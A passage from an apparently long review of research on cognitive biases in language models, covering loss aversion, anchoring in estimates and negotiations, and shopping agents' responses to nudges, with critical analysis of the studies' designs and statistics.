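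GPT-4o accepted about twice as many tosses after the second abstract as after the first. Qwen's λ changed much less, from 1.17 to 1.05. After Walasek and colleagues' abstract, both models accepted a number of tosses between their totals for the other two abstracts.

GPT-4o was also given the full papers, without their references or figures. Its λ was 1.52 after Brown and colleagues' paper and 1.08 after Yechiam and Zeif's. The full papers had a weaker effect than the abstracts, possibly because the main result made up less of the text.

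Yechiam and Tarabeih explain these results as mimicry. In their view, models copy reported human behaviour even when the text calls it a bias, so research on biases could become a self-fulfilling prophecy. A simpler explanation is that the model was following instructions. In every condition with a paper, they told it to answer "using *only* the information provided below". The paper describes how people weigh losses, not how the model does, so the most literal way to obey is to answer as those people would.

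The scores fit this explanation well. Someone applying Brown and colleagues' λ of 1.96 as a rule would accept a loss only if it was below 6/1.96, or about $3.06. They would accept the $3 loss, reject the $4 loss and score 1.75, close to GPT-4o's average of 1.79. Someone applying a λ of 1.07 would accept losses up to $5.61 and score 1.10, close to GPT-4o's 1.04. A model that understood the abstract and followed the instruction would answer almost the same way as one that copied without understanding. Qwen's small change doesn't fit either account especially well.

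The control group doesn't separate the two explanations, because those runs had neither a paper nor the instruction. A better control would use the same abstract without the instruction, or the instruction with an unrelated abstract. If λ stayed near 1.8 with the abstract alone, the case for mimicry would be much stronger.

Other parts of the study support mimicry more directly. The quoted prompt for the invented crowd did not tell the models to use only the supplied information, and they still followed the crowd, so obedience to that instruction can't explain all the copying. However, this prompt gave the majority's answer to every toss, which makes copying easier than in the experiment with abstracts.

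The claim about a self-fulfilling prophecy goes beyond what either result shows. Yechiam and Tarabeih put papers into the prompt, not into the training data. GPT-4o's training data very probably included many descriptions of loss aversion, often with a λ of about 2. If training on such descriptions were enough to make a model loss-averse, GPT-4o should have scored well above 1.09 without a paper in the prompt.

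Even if the simpler explanation is correct, the effect could matter in practice. An application that tells a model to rely only on supplied documents gives it much the same instruction. If one of those documents describes cautious investors, the model might reject gambles that its user would want to take. Whoever chose the documents would have influenced the decision without changing the odds or the payoffs.

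### Judging all the gambles together

Yechiam and Tarabeih also tested whether considering similar decisions side by side, a remedy that helps people, would help GPT-4o. They had it answer all six coin tosses at once instead of one after another. (The paper calls this a rerun of the second currency experiment but lists the coin-toss gambles.) The described crowd now made a clear difference only when the gain and the loss were both $6.

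At that point both answers have the same average payoff, so following the crowd doesn't lower it. GPT-4o mostly stopped copying the crowd when one answer had a higher average payoff. Showing the whole list may have made it easier to recognize that the decisions required the same calculation.

Presenting gambles together doesn't always lower λ, the weight given to losses relative to gains. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Kimi K2.5's λ rose from 1.07 when it judged gambles separately to 1.18 when it could see its earlier answers, and to 1.28 when it judged them all in one prompt. GPT-5 nano's stayed between 1.01 and 1.04. These figures come from a fit that includes gambles with only gains or only losses, so they partly reflect how consistently the models chose. Kimi K2.5 also hadn't been given a description of a loss-averse crowd, so it had no copied bias for the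 joint format to remove.

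## Anchoring in numerical estimates

In anchoring tests, subjects estimate a number instead of making a choice. *Anchors in the Machine* (Valencia-Clavijo, 2025) repeats Tversky and Kahneman's classic 1974 test. In the original, participants saw the number 10 or 65, supposedly produced by chance. They said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, and then gave their own estimate. The median estimate was 25% after the low number and 45% after the high one.

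The anchoring index expresses this as a share of the distance between the anchors:

index = (median after high anchor − median after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

In this example, the anchoring index is (45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 20/55, or about 0.36. An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 means the estimates were as far apart as the anchors. The index doesn't measure accuracy, because an anchor close to the true value can improve an estimate.

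### Forecasts with a hint

Lou and Sun (2024), in *Anchoring Bias in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o 62 questions from an online prediction game, on topics such as share prices, the weather and flight times. Each question had three versions, all of which included one background fact. The control version added nothing else, the second added a low number, and the third added a high number. Each model answered each version 30 times.

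One question asked for the temperature in Ottawa at 1 pm on Sunday. The background fact was the previous Sunday's temperature, 68°F, and the added hint was another player's prediction of 60°F or 76°F.

The hints nearly always moved the answers in the expected direction. Excluding eight questions with an irrelevant background fact, Lou and Sun count 11 exceptions in 162 comparisons, nine of them from GPT-3.5. Their printed results contain at least 14 exceptions, four of them from the stronger models, but most of these reversals are small. Lou and Sun conclude that anchors influence stronger models more consistently.

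Although GPT-4 showed anchoring more consistently, GPT-3.5's average answer moved further on most of the questions with factual hints. GPT-3.5's answers also varied more between runs, so some of its exceptions were probably due to chance.

GPT-4's average index was 0.45, compared with 0.61 for people who answered the same questions in an earlier study. But its index depended heavily on the source of the hint. When the hints were the previous Tuesday's lowest and highest Tesla share prices, GPT-4's average answers differed by 24% of the gap between them. On the 12 questions where the hint was another player's prediction, its answers differed by an average of 88% of the gap. On two of those questions, the answers differed by exactly as much as the hints, which suggests that GPT-4 repeated the prediction.

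The control answers also depended on a number in the prompt. When given no prediction, GPT-4 forecast 68°F for Ottawa, the same temperature as the previous Sunday. Lou and Sun use such answers as their "bias-free" benchmark, so they measure how much a second number shifts an answer that may already be anchored to the first.

### What reduced the effect

Lou and Sun tried four remedies on the 12 questions with players' predictions. They asked the models to reason step by step (chain-of-thought), to state general principles first, to reflect on and correct their answer, or to ignore the prediction. None clearly helped. GPT-4's answers still moved by 87 to 92% of the gap on average, about the same as without a remedy. On one question, GPT-4 and GPT-4o both followed the prediction completely even when told to ignore it.

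Showing GPT-4 both predictions worked better. For Ottawa, its average forecast was 60.9°F with the low prediction, 75.7°F with the high one, and 68.5°F with both. When shown both, GPT-4 gave answers close to the control answer on the eight questions where the two predictions lay on either side of it.

On the other four questions, both predictions were on the same side of the control answer, and the remedy failed. On one of them, the control answer was 6, and GPT-4 answered 9 and 11.7 when given each prediction alone and 10 when given both. Its answers seem to have fallen between the two predictions, so errors cancelled out only when they were in opposite directions. A seller who supplied two inflated valuations could therefore still raise the model's estimate.

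Later attempts to reduce anchoring have had mixed results. Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, had two small open models set a standard for their thinking before they answered. In Llama 3.1 8B, this halved the share of classic-style questions that showed clear anchoring, from 38% to 19%. In Qwen2.5-7B, that share fell from 43% to 35%, but the share of questions affected by an irrelevant number rose from 35% to 50%. Giving the models background knowledge sometimes made anchoring worse.

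Longer thinking hadn't reduced anchoring in Kraishan's management scenarios. Telling the models to restate every number before answering lowered it in all five scenarios where this was tested, but the average reduction was only 1.5% of the answer scale, just short of statistical significance.

Another way to try to reduce anchoring is to ask a model for several estimates and average them. In a study of five biases, *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) had models give five estimates with weights. None of the 45 tests fixed in advance found a reduction in anchoring larger than the minimum Jhang considered meaningful. The only effect above that minimum was an increase in error in the hindsight experiment.

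An application could avoid anchoring by asking the model for an estimate before showing it the anchor. It would then need a separate step to determine how much weight the anchor deserves.

### More models and other anchors

Models other than those Lou and Sun tested also show anchoring. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) put 20 models in the role of managers allocating a resource. In one example, a marketing manager first says whether to spend more than 87% of a budget on promoting a service, and then chooses what share to spend. The average anchoring score was 0.39 on a scale from −1 to 1, and GPT-4o's was 0.60. Only one model scored below zero, at −0.05. These scores aren't comparable with the anchoring index, which uses a different formula.

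Huang, Bie and colleagues tested 11 models on 60 questions in the classic two-step form. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest anchoring index, at 0.28, followed by Qwen3-235B with thinking on (0.32) and GPT-4o (0.34). Llama 3.2 1B had the highest, at 0.62. Five of the models were below the range the paper gives as typical for humans, 0.4 to 0.6.

This is modest evidence that reasoning helps, because GPT-4o, which doesn't use extended reasoning, scored almost as low as Qwen3, and the study didn't compare the same model with and without reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 also generated the candidate questions, which human annotators then filtered. In Kraishan's comparison of reasoning and conversational models, anchoring was the only one of the six biases that moved all seven models in the same direction as humans.

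The index in the 11-model study also takes the absolute value of each shift, so a model whose estimates move away from the anchors still gets a positive score. Random variation can also raise the average instead of cancelling out.

The study's test of irrelevant numbers has the same problem. It put a sentence such as "The slot machine stopped on 114" before a question about the weight of a pelican, and measured how much the answer changed. A question counted as anchored if the average change was above 20% and statistically significant, whether or not the answer moved towards 114. With the slot machine sentence, 5% of questions counted as anchored for Qwen3 and 68% for Llama 3.2 1B. The sentence clearly changed Llama's answers, but this measure can't show that they moved towards the number.

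### Shifts in the probabilities of answers

Valencia-Clavijo asked six small, older open models what percentage of UN members belong to groups such as Asian or French-speaking countries. He read the models' probabilities directly to avoid random variation. Five prompts used anchors of 10 and 65, and five used other pairs that were also 55 points apart.

For each prompt, he calculated the probability of every answer from 0% to 100% and scaled the 101 probabilities to add up to 1. He then multiplied each answer by its probability and added the results to get the expected answer. A model that put half its probability on 20% and half on 60% would have an expected answer of 40%.

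The table shows how much higher the expected answer was after the high anchor. The averages are calculated from his results for the ten prompts. Dividing them by 55 gives a version of the anchoring index that uses expected answers instead of medians.

| Model | Average shift, points | Range of shifts | Index | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 24.3 | 11.6 to 35.7 | 0.44 | 9.83 |
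| Llama-2-7B | 22.4 | −5.9 to 53.3 | 0.41 | 4.60 |
| Falcon-RW-1B | 21.4 | 13.2 to 29.2 | 0.39 | 1.32 |
| GPT-2 | 10.6 | 3.6 to 13.4 | 0.19 | 2.89 |
| GPT-Neo-125M | 7.4 | 4.3 to 10.6 | 0.13 | −1.95 |
| Phi-2 | 5.6 | 1.5 to 12.1 | 0.10 | 5.89 |

The shift was positive in 58 of the 60 comparisons. Both exceptions came from Llama-2-7B, which was also the least predictable model. On the question about Asian countries, raising the anchor from 10 to 65 increased its expected answer by 25 points, but raising it from 15 to 70 lowered the answer by 4 points. On the question about EU members, its expected answers nearly matched the anchors, at 30.9 after an anchor of 30 and 84.2 after an anchor of 85.

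Valencia-Clavijo left the original question about African countries out of his rankings because it might have been in the models' training data. Llama-2-7B's answers differed by 63 points, but they should have differed by about 20 if it had memorized the human medians.

### What the Banzhaf values measure

Valencia-Clavijo also tried to separate the anchor's effect from that of the rest of the prompt. He divided the prompt into four parts: the opening scene, the comparison question, the request for an estimate, and the anchor number. He then estimated each part's contribution using the Banzhaf value, originally a measure of voting power.

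The calculation removes parts of the prompt in every possible combination. The other three parts can be present or absent in eight ways. For each of these, one compares the log-probability of an answer with and without the anchor, and the Banzhaf value is the average of the eight differences:

β(i) = (1/8) Σ [v_i(S with anchor) − v_i(S)]

Here v_i(S) is the logarithm of the probability of answer i when the prompt contains only the parts in S. If β is 0.69, adding the anchor roughly doubles the answer's probability, because e^0.69 ≈ 2.

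Valencia-Clavijo averaged β over all 101 answers for each anchor, then subtracted the low-anchor average from the high-anchor average. For Gemma-2B, the difference on the question about South American countries was 2.45, which corresponds to a factor of about 11.5. For GPT-Neo-125M, the difference was negative on eight of ten prompts, even though its expected answer rose every time.

This mismatch can arise because the average over all answers doesn't measure a pull towards the anchor. Suppose the high anchor makes every answer from 0% to 100% twice as likely as the low anchor does, relative to other text the model could produce. The average β could rise, but the scaled probabilities and the expected answer would stay the same. Measuring the pull would require comparing the anchor's contribution to answers near 65 with its contribution to answers near 10.

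The combined score in the table has the same problem, because it mixes the shift in answers with the change in β, the statistical significance of both, and whether they agree. Phi-2 therefore ranks second with the smallest average shift, while Falcon-RW-1B ranks fifth with a shift almost four times as large. The expected answers are a better guide to how strongly each model anchors.

### When following the anchor is reasonable

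A person who doesn't know an answer should pay attention to a number from a source that might. Suppose the person's own best guess is m, and the uncertainty about it has variance s². A source suggests the number a, with an error of variance t². If the two errors are independent and follow a normal distribution, the best estimate is

(1 − w)m + wa, where w = s² / (s² + t²)

Switching between a high and a low anchor changes only a, so the anchoring index equals w. If the source is as reliable as the person's own guess, the index should be 0.5, the middle of the human range. If the person knows the answer, s² is close to zero and so is the index. If the question is about the exports of an invented country, the person knows nothing about it, and the index should approach 1 unless there is reason to distrust the anchor.

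A model that ignored anchors on familiar facts and followed them on invented quantities might therefore be using the available information sensibly. Many of Lou and Sun's results might also reflect sensible use of information, because last week's share prices and another player's forecast are both relevant to a prediction. An index of 0.45 isn't in itself an error. GPT-4's near-total reliance on individual players is harder to defend, since nothing in the prompt showed that they were good forecasters.

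Confidence seems to affect models in roughly the way the formula suggests. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) reports Owusu and Feldman's finding that models can resist an anchor when they are confident but wrong, and follow it when they are unsure but right, and calls this a failure of robustness. But a model can only weigh a clue against its own confidence, so the failure may come from misplaced confidence rather than from how the model uses the anchor.

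Someone who invents a source for a number can mislead even a sensible estimator. The formula gives weight to a number presented as reliable, and a model that can't check where the number came from may give it too much weight.

### Separating bias from inference

If the model is told that a number is random, the number contains no information about the answer, so w should be zero and any effect on the estimate is an error. Jhang's anchoring experiment uses this idea by presenting the same numbers either as the output of an unrelated random-number generator or as figures from a reliable source.

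The anchors are 1.5 times the true value and the true value divided by 1.5. Because they differ from the truth by equal ratios, Jhang calculates the index with logarithms:

index = [ln(estimate after high anchor) − ln(estimate after low anchor)] / [ln(high anchor) − ln(low anchor)]

If the true value is 300, the anchors are 450 and 200. Estimates of 330 and 280 give an index of ln(330/280) / ln(450/200) ≈ 0.20, which would be a small bias if the anchors came from a random source. If the same model had an index of 0.70 when they came from the reliable source, the difference of 0.50 would show how much it took the source into account.

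A model that can already answer the question correctly can ignore both sources, so a difference of zero doesn't necessarily mean that it fails to distinguish them. A fuller experiment would also vary how familiar the quantities are to the model, from well-known facts to invented values, and measure its uncertainty by asking each question repeatedly without an anchor. It would omit the "higher or lower" question in some runs, because that question may imply that the anchor is plausible.

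A model that draws sensible inferences should have an anchoring index near zero for random numbers, however much it knows. For reliable numbers, its index should rise as its own uncertainty rises. A model that merely repeats numbers from the prompt would have about the same index for both kinds of numbers.

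## Opening offers between bargaining agents

In a negotiation, the anchor is an opening offer, and whoever makes it profits if the final price ends up close to it. Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, tested whether selling agents could exploit this. They had two models bargain for up to 20 turns over each of 161 products from a dataset of online haggling. Each product had a target price for the seller and a lower one for the buyer.

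The experiment had three conditions, with 322 negotiations in each. In the first, neither agent received tactical advice. In the second, the seller was instructed to open above its target price but was not given a figure. In the third, the seller had the same instruction and the buyer was told about it.

### Where the prices settled

The study reports utility scores instead of average prices, but the formula can be reversed. If B is the buyer's target, S the seller's target and p the final price, the buyer's utility is

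u = (B + 0.7(S − B) − p) / (0.7(S − B))

The price therefore lies a fraction 0.7(1 − u) of the way from the buyer's target to the seller's. GPT-4o buyers averaged u = −0.04 in the first condition, which puts the price 0.7 × 1.04 ≈ 73% of the way to the seller's target. The table gives all results this way, so a lower figure is better for the buyer.

| Seller | Buyer | No instruction | Seller opens high | Buyer also warned |
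|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 73% | 99% | 94% |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 56% | 94% | 85% |
| Llama 3 | Llama 3 | 41% | 85% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5 | Qwen2.5 | 69% | 97% | 83% |
| GPT-4o | o1 | 55% | 83% | 69% |
| Qwen2.5 | QwQ | 50% | 67% | 49% |

Opening high raised the price for every pair. Three of the four conversational buyers paid nearly the seller's full target. They had a target price but no maximum, which may partly explain why they conceded so much.

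In one example, the seller of an apartment had a target of $2,550 and the buyer a target of $1,530. Without the instruction, a GPT-4o seller opened at $2,550 and settled at $2,150. With it, the seller opened at $2,750 and settled at $2,450, a gain of $300. Scaled to the same apartment, the average effect is about $270 for GPT-4o and about $450 for Llama 3.

The opening price in this example rose by only $200, so the seller also conceded $100 less afterwards. This is a single pair of conversations, but it suggests that the instruction may change how firmly a seller bargains as well as its first price.

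Takenami and colleagues closely examined 50 pairs of GPT-4o negotiations, and in 32 of them the buyer reported higher satisfaction with the more expensive deal. They suggest that buyers see a reduction from a high opening price as a success, as people sometimes do. If so, the opening price serves as a reference point. The average differences in satisfaction were small, but an owner who asks an agent whether it got a good deal may learn little from the answer.

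### Warnings and reasoning buyers

Warning the buyer undid only part of the price increase: about a sixth for GPT-4o, a quarter for GPT-4, 30% for Llama 3 and half for Qwen2.5. Takenami and colleagues compare this to a study of property valuation in which knowing about anchoring didn't protect people from it. Their experiment had no human bargainers, so the sizes of the effects in models and people can't be compared.

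The two reasoning models, o1 and QwQ, paid less than the corresponding conversational buyers in all three conditions, but o1 resisted the anchor better than GPT-4o only when the buyer was warned. When the seller opened high and the buyer had no warning, o1's utility fell by 0.40 and GPT-4o's by 0.38. With a warning, o1's fell by 0.20 and GPT-4o's by 0.32. In the apartment example with a warning, the seller opened at $2,850, and GPT-4o paid $2,400 while o1 paid $1,950.

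QwQ resisted anchoring better than Qwen2.5 even without a warning, and with one it paid no more than when the seller had no instruction. The study's claim that reasoning models are less prone to anchoring holds for QwQ, but for o1 only when it was warned about the tactic. QwQ was developed from Qwen2.5, so the comparison is closer than most, but the models also differ in training. The study didn't test the same model with and without reasoning.

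The prompts also gave each agent a random personality, such as very agreeable or slightly anxious. None of the five traits correlated significantly with how far the buyer's utility fell.

### Two asking prices for one camera

In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada et al., 2026), the researchers set the opening price for a camera. The seller asked for $550 in one version and $520 in another, and the buyer made the first offer in a third. The table shows the average final prices for three buyers.

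| Buyer | Seller asks $550 | Seller asks $520 | Buyer opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $444.60 | $432.10 | $422.60 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | $470.20 | $455.40 | $434.70 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $481.40 | $476.00 | $485.60 |

When the seller asked for $30 more, Gemini 1.5 Pro paid $12.50 more, Gemini 1.0 Pro $14.80 more and Gemini 1.5 Flash $5.40 more. A seller couldn't count on gaining at the same rate from a much higher asking price, because the buyer might walk away.

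The smallest of these gains could easily be chance, since Oh and colleagues ran ten negotiations for each pairing of models and don't report how much the camera prices varied. Many negotiations also fail. Gemini 1.5 Flash reached a deal only 62% of the time across all the products in this type of market.

Oh and colleagues conclude that the buyer may gain by going first. Compared with the $520 asking price, going first saved Gemini 1.5 Pro $9.50 and Gemini 1.0 Pro $20.70, but Gemini 1.5 Flash paid $9.60 more. An opening offer helps a buyer only if it is low enough, and the results don't include these offers. Weaker models can also undermine their own position. As the buyer in one negotiation, GPT-4o-mini offered $480, lowered its offer to $475 and then $450, and returned to $480 before agreeing.

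These prices had already appeared in *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2025). The 2026 paper adds buyers such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in other tests, but doesn't repeat the camera experiment with them.

### Why a correlation doesn't prove anchoring

High opening offers can correlate with high final prices without influencing them. Suppose one seller paid $400 for a camera and asks $520, while another paid $440 and asks $550. Each faces a buyer who will pay at most $500, and each settles halfway between what the seller paid and the buyer's limit, at $450 and $470. The seller who asks more also gets a higher final price, but only because both prices reflect what the seller paid.

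An opening offer can also influence the other side by giving it information. A buyer who can't see the seller's cost may reasonably take a high asking price as a sign that the cost is high, just as it may be reasonable to give weight to a number from a reliable source when making an estimate.

*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) shows how much the opening offer matters in supply contracts. Nine models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, bargained with copies of themselves over a quantity and a total payment. The buyer knew whether demand for the product would be high (80 units on average) or low (40 units). The seller knew only that the two were equally likely. The buyer opened 1,080 negotiations and the seller opened another 1,080. The table shows the correlations between the opening and final terms.

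| Who opens | Buyer's demand | Quantity | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | All | 0.911 | 0.862 |
| Buyer | High | 0.349 | 0.687 |
| Buyer | Low | 0.310 | 0.628 |
| Seller | All | 0.164 | 0.381 |
| Seller | High | 0.435 | 0.725 |
| Seller | Low | 0.269 | 0.478 |

Most of the 0.911 comes from the difference between the two kinds of buyer, so it is weaker evidence of anchoring than it appears. High-demand buyers opened at 77.8 units on average and low-demand buyers at 41.6, close to what each needed. The final quantities averaged 74.3 and 41.9, with standard deviations of 9.4 and 4.8.

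Now suppose every buyer had opened at exactly the average for its type, so that the offer revealed its demand and nothing else. Half the distance between the final averages is 16.2, and the average variance within the types is about 55.7. The correlation would be

16.2 / √(16.2² + 55.7) ≈ 0.91

This almost equals the reported figure, without any effect from the opening number itself. Among buyers with the same demand, the actual correlation falls to about a third.

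Sellers open without knowing the buyer's demand. They proposed 60.5 units on average, about midway between the two buyer types, and the final quantity then moved to around 74 or 40 depending on the buyer. The overall correlation is only 0.164 because similar openings led to two very different deals. With high-demand buyers, the seller's opening predicted the final terms slightly better than the buyer's own opening did, so Liang and Xu's description of sellers' openings as weaker anchors than buyers' doesn't hold for every type.

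Within each buyer type, the opening payment predicted the outcome better than the opening quantity did. This is probably because a single quantity, 80 or 40 units, maximizes the profit the two sides share. The payment only divides that profit, so the opening offer can influence it more. When all buyers are combined, the payment correlation also reflects quantity, since more units cost more.

Even the correlations within each type don't prove anchoring. Both agents' prompts included how much each side would lose from delay, which could affect both the first offer and the final price. The models also bargain differently. When each model played against itself, GPT-5.2 buyers kept 38% of the total profit and Qwen3-Max buyers kept 91%. A model that makes low offers as a buyer and accepts them as a seller would produce a correlation between first offers and final prices even if the first offer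 had no effect.

### Which design controls for this

Of the three studies, the camera experiment controls most directly for differences in the seller's valuation, because the researchers set the asking price and report no change in the camera or its cost. The apartment study also kept each product's target prices the same across conditions, but let the seller choose its own opening offer. The supply-chain study didn't vary the opening offer independently of the buyer's demand. Separating the buyers by type removes only one source of the correlation, so the study can't show how much money a higher opening offer would earn.

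The camera experiment still doesn't separate bias from reasonable inference, because the buyer couldn't see the seller's cost or know that the researchers had picked the price. The higher price may also have led the seller to hold out for more, since the seller prompt that Oh and colleagues print for a related market lists a selling price for each camera.

The warning in the apartment study is a better test of inference, because a buyer who knows that a high opening offer is a tactic has less reason to treat it as evidence of value. Most warned buyers still paid more than they did when the seller had no instruction. This result supports anchoring, although firmer bargaining by the seller could also have produced it.

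*TERMS-Bench* (2026), a bargaining benchmark, randomises how harsh the opponent's first offer is relative to the worst price the opponent would accept, and hides that setting from the agent being tested. Researchers could use this to compare negotiations in which the opponent's limit is the same but the opening differs. They could also tell some agents that the harshness is random, which would remove the reason to infer anything from it.

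### Going first and opening aggressively

Going first made almost no difference in the supply-chain study. Buyers kept 54.1% of the profit when they opened and 52.8% when the seller did, even though both agents had a prompt stating that the proposer gets the larger share.

An aggressive opening offer may matter more when the opponent doesn't make one too. In its first offers, Gemini 3 Pro claimed 82 to 92% of the profit. Against a copy of itself, it got 54% as a buyer, but against GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max it averaged 67%. Liang and Xu attribute this partly to its opening offers and partly to how it made concessions, but their experiment can't separate the two.

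An opening offer can also give away an advantage. In *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), agents bargained by exchanging only prices, and both sides could gain from any deal between $225,000 and $235,000. GPT-4.1-mini sellers weakened their position by revealing early on the lowest price they would accept. All the model buyers started at $225,000, the bottom of that range, while people started near the middle.

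Developers can train an agent to open more aggressively. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) includes a negotiation in which a trained buyer had a budget of $56 and the seller's cost was $23.24. The buyer offered $25, the seller asked for $35, and they settled at $30, which gave the buyer about 79% of the available gain. The paper reports that the untrained agent settled at a much higher price. However, this single transcript was chosen as an illustration, so it doesn't show how much such training usually earns.

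## Shopping agents and the wording of the shop

A bargaining agent deals with one opponent's offers, but a shopping agent reads pages full of ratings, best-seller claims, expert endorsements and preselected options. Some of these are nudges, which change how the options are presented but not the options themselves. An agent that follows every nudge is suggestible but not necessarily loss-averse, because most nudges don't involve gains, losses or a reference point.

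### Paying to look before choosing

In *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025) gave eight models a game that other researchers had designed for people. The later version, *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2026), covers fourteen models, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

The player chooses one of several baskets of prizes. The points for each kind of prize are visible, but the number of prizes in each basket is hidden, and revealing one number usually takes 2 points off the player's score. If prize A is worth 19 points and prize B 11, a basket with eight As and three Bs is worth 8 × 19 + 3 × 11 = 185 points. A player who revealed six numbers before choosing it would keep 185 − 12 = 173. A basket chosen without revealing any numbers is worth 150 points on average, and the best strategy earns about 184 after deductions.

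The experiments tested four kinds of nudge:

- **Default:** the game offers one basket at the start, which the player can accept or decline. It is the basket with the most prizes, whatever they are worth.
- **Suggestion:** the game recommends a random basket and reveals its largest number for free, either at the start or after the player has picked a basket.
- **Highlighting:** revealing numbers for one random prize costs 1 point instead of 3.
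- **Optimal nudge:** the game starts with six numbers already visible. Three are random, and a mathematical model of how people search picks the other three to help the player earn as much as possible.

For defaults, suggestions and highlighting, the table compares the models with people who had played the same games.

| Behaviour | People | Models significantly above people | Models significantly below people |
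|---|---|---|---|
| Took the default basket | 88% | Seven models, 94–100% | None reported |
| Took an early suggestion | 35% | Eight models | None reported |
| Took a late suggestion | 25% | Many models, 42–77% | Gemini 2.5 Flash (13%), o3 Mini (7%) |
| Looked first at the highlighted prize when another was worth more | 57% | Eight models, 83–100% | None reported |

GPT-5, o3 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, run at their providers' usual reasoning settings, did not differ significantly from people on any of these measures.

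Following a nudge isn't always a mistake. In the preprint, GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, o3 Mini and Claude 3 Haiku each averaged 179.5 points when offered a default, while people averaged 174.9. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but these models clearly lost no points by taking the default every time. People weren't selective either, and accepted the default equally often whether or not it was the best basket.

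A suggestion also carries some information. In one example from the preprint, the suggested basket has eight A prizes worth 19 points each. Those prizes alone are worth 152 points, slightly more than the average total for an unseen basket. Even so, the models seem to have relied on suggestions too much. Without a suggestion, GPT-4o and people both earned 171 points. With an early suggestion, none of the eight models averaged more than 159, while people averaged 172.

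Highlighting makes some information cheaper, so it is not a pure nudge. The lower price gives a player a reason to start with the cheaper row, though that reason is weaker when another prize is worth far more.

The optimal nudge doesn't recommend a basket, so its effect is measured by the points earned. People averaged 163 points when all six visible numbers were random and 175 with the optimal nudge. GPT-5's average rose from 172 to 180.

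### What reduced the sensitivity

Cherep and colleagues tried asking the models to reason step by step and showing them 12 games played by people, but neither removed the models' sensitivity to nudges. The human examples did make some models search more like people. Without them, GPT-3.5 Turbo rarely uncovered anything, while GPT-4o Mini often spent points to uncover whole rows or columns. In games that began with six numbers already visible, GPT-4o Mini earned 130 to 138 points, less than a blind choice would have earned.

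More reasoning helped with some nudges. GPT-5 took the default 99% of the time with minimal reasoning, but with medium reasoning it did so less often than people did. Since the default had such a high payoff, declining it more often isn't clearly an improvement. With low reasoning, GPT-5 still accepted 60% of early suggestions but only 13% of late ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro followed poor highlights more often with medium reasoning than with low.

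In the default game, GPT-5 cost nearly 30 times as much to run with low reasoning as with minimal reasoning, and over 100 times as much with medium. Adding a default also roughly tripled the cost of running Gemini 2.5 Pro. A company that wants cheap shopping agents may therefore choose the settings that make them easiest to influence.

### A shop with edited pages

The basket game has no brands, reviews or real products. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested 17 models in OneStopMarket, a realistic online shop used to evaluate agents. Their software, ABxLab, fetches each page from the website, edits the HTML, and passes the edited page to the agent. It can change a price or a rating, or add a sentence below the product's title. The same method works on other websites.

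The agent starts with two products open in separate tabs and must add the better one to the cart. It has up to ten actions to visit the tabs, scroll and decide. It also keeps notes, and in a printed example it copies a "final sale" warning into them before switching tabs, so a seller's wording can still affect the choice after the agent has left the page.

The trials tested ten added sentences, including "This product is a best seller!", an endorsement from the review site Wirecutter, a warning that the offer would end within the hour, and "Buy 1 Get 1 Free". Each sentence appeared on the first product, the second, or neither, across 50 pairs of products. In the original pairs, ratings differed by at most 10 percentage points and prices by at most 50%. Two further sets of trials used pairs with equal ratings, one keeping the products' own prices and the other making the prices equal too.

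The table shows how many percentage points each feature added to a product's chance of being chosen. A negative figure in the first column means the agent favoured the product it saw second. All columns except the last are for the original pairs.

| Chooser | Seen first | Higher rating | Lower price | Nudge | Nudge, equal ratings and prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −9.2 | 46.7 | 32.5 | 37.2 | 55.9 |
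| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −2.0 | 48.8 | 33.8 | 31.2 | 55.8 |
| GPT-4o | −10.0 | 33.8 | 31.9 | 30.7 | 62.1 |
| GPT-5 | 16.7 | 61.8 | 24.5 | 13.4 | 53.3 |
| o3 | 13.4 | 77.6 | 15.2 | 7.7 | 48.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.2 | 64.7 | 30.2 | 1.4 | 9.7 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 88.8 | 2.9 | −0.9 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| People | 4.0 | 5.0 | 9.4 | 9.9 | not tested |

In the original pairs, the only ones people saw, nine of the 17 models responded less to nudges than people did. This doesn't support Cherep and colleagues' conclusion that agents are more susceptible than people on every dimension measured. The models' higher average sensitivity comes largely from ratings and prices, which someone told to buy the best product has good reason to consider.

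The human figures may also understate how strongly each person reacts. Thirty people made 50 choices each in a simplified interface, and the results are averages across all of them. If half always bought the cheaper product and half always bought the more expensive one, the average effect of price would be zero, even though each person chose strictly by price.

Nudges had much larger effects when ratings and prices were equal. For o3, the effect rose from 7.7 to 48.4 points. But in those trials the added sentence was often the clearest difference between two similar products, so relying on it might do the user little harm. The larger figure isn't evidence that o3 would choose a worse product because of a badge.

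Some of the results suggest crude decision rules. Many models chose mainly by rating, and by price when the ratings were equal. The size of the price difference mattered little, and even doubling the price only modestly changed which product the agents chose. A seller might therefore win many sales with a small price cut, as long as the cut makes the product clearly cheaper.

### How much a sentence is worth

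A change in percentage points doesn't show how much money a sentence could cost the user. Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo measure this in *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) by finding the price difference that cancels a sentence's effect:

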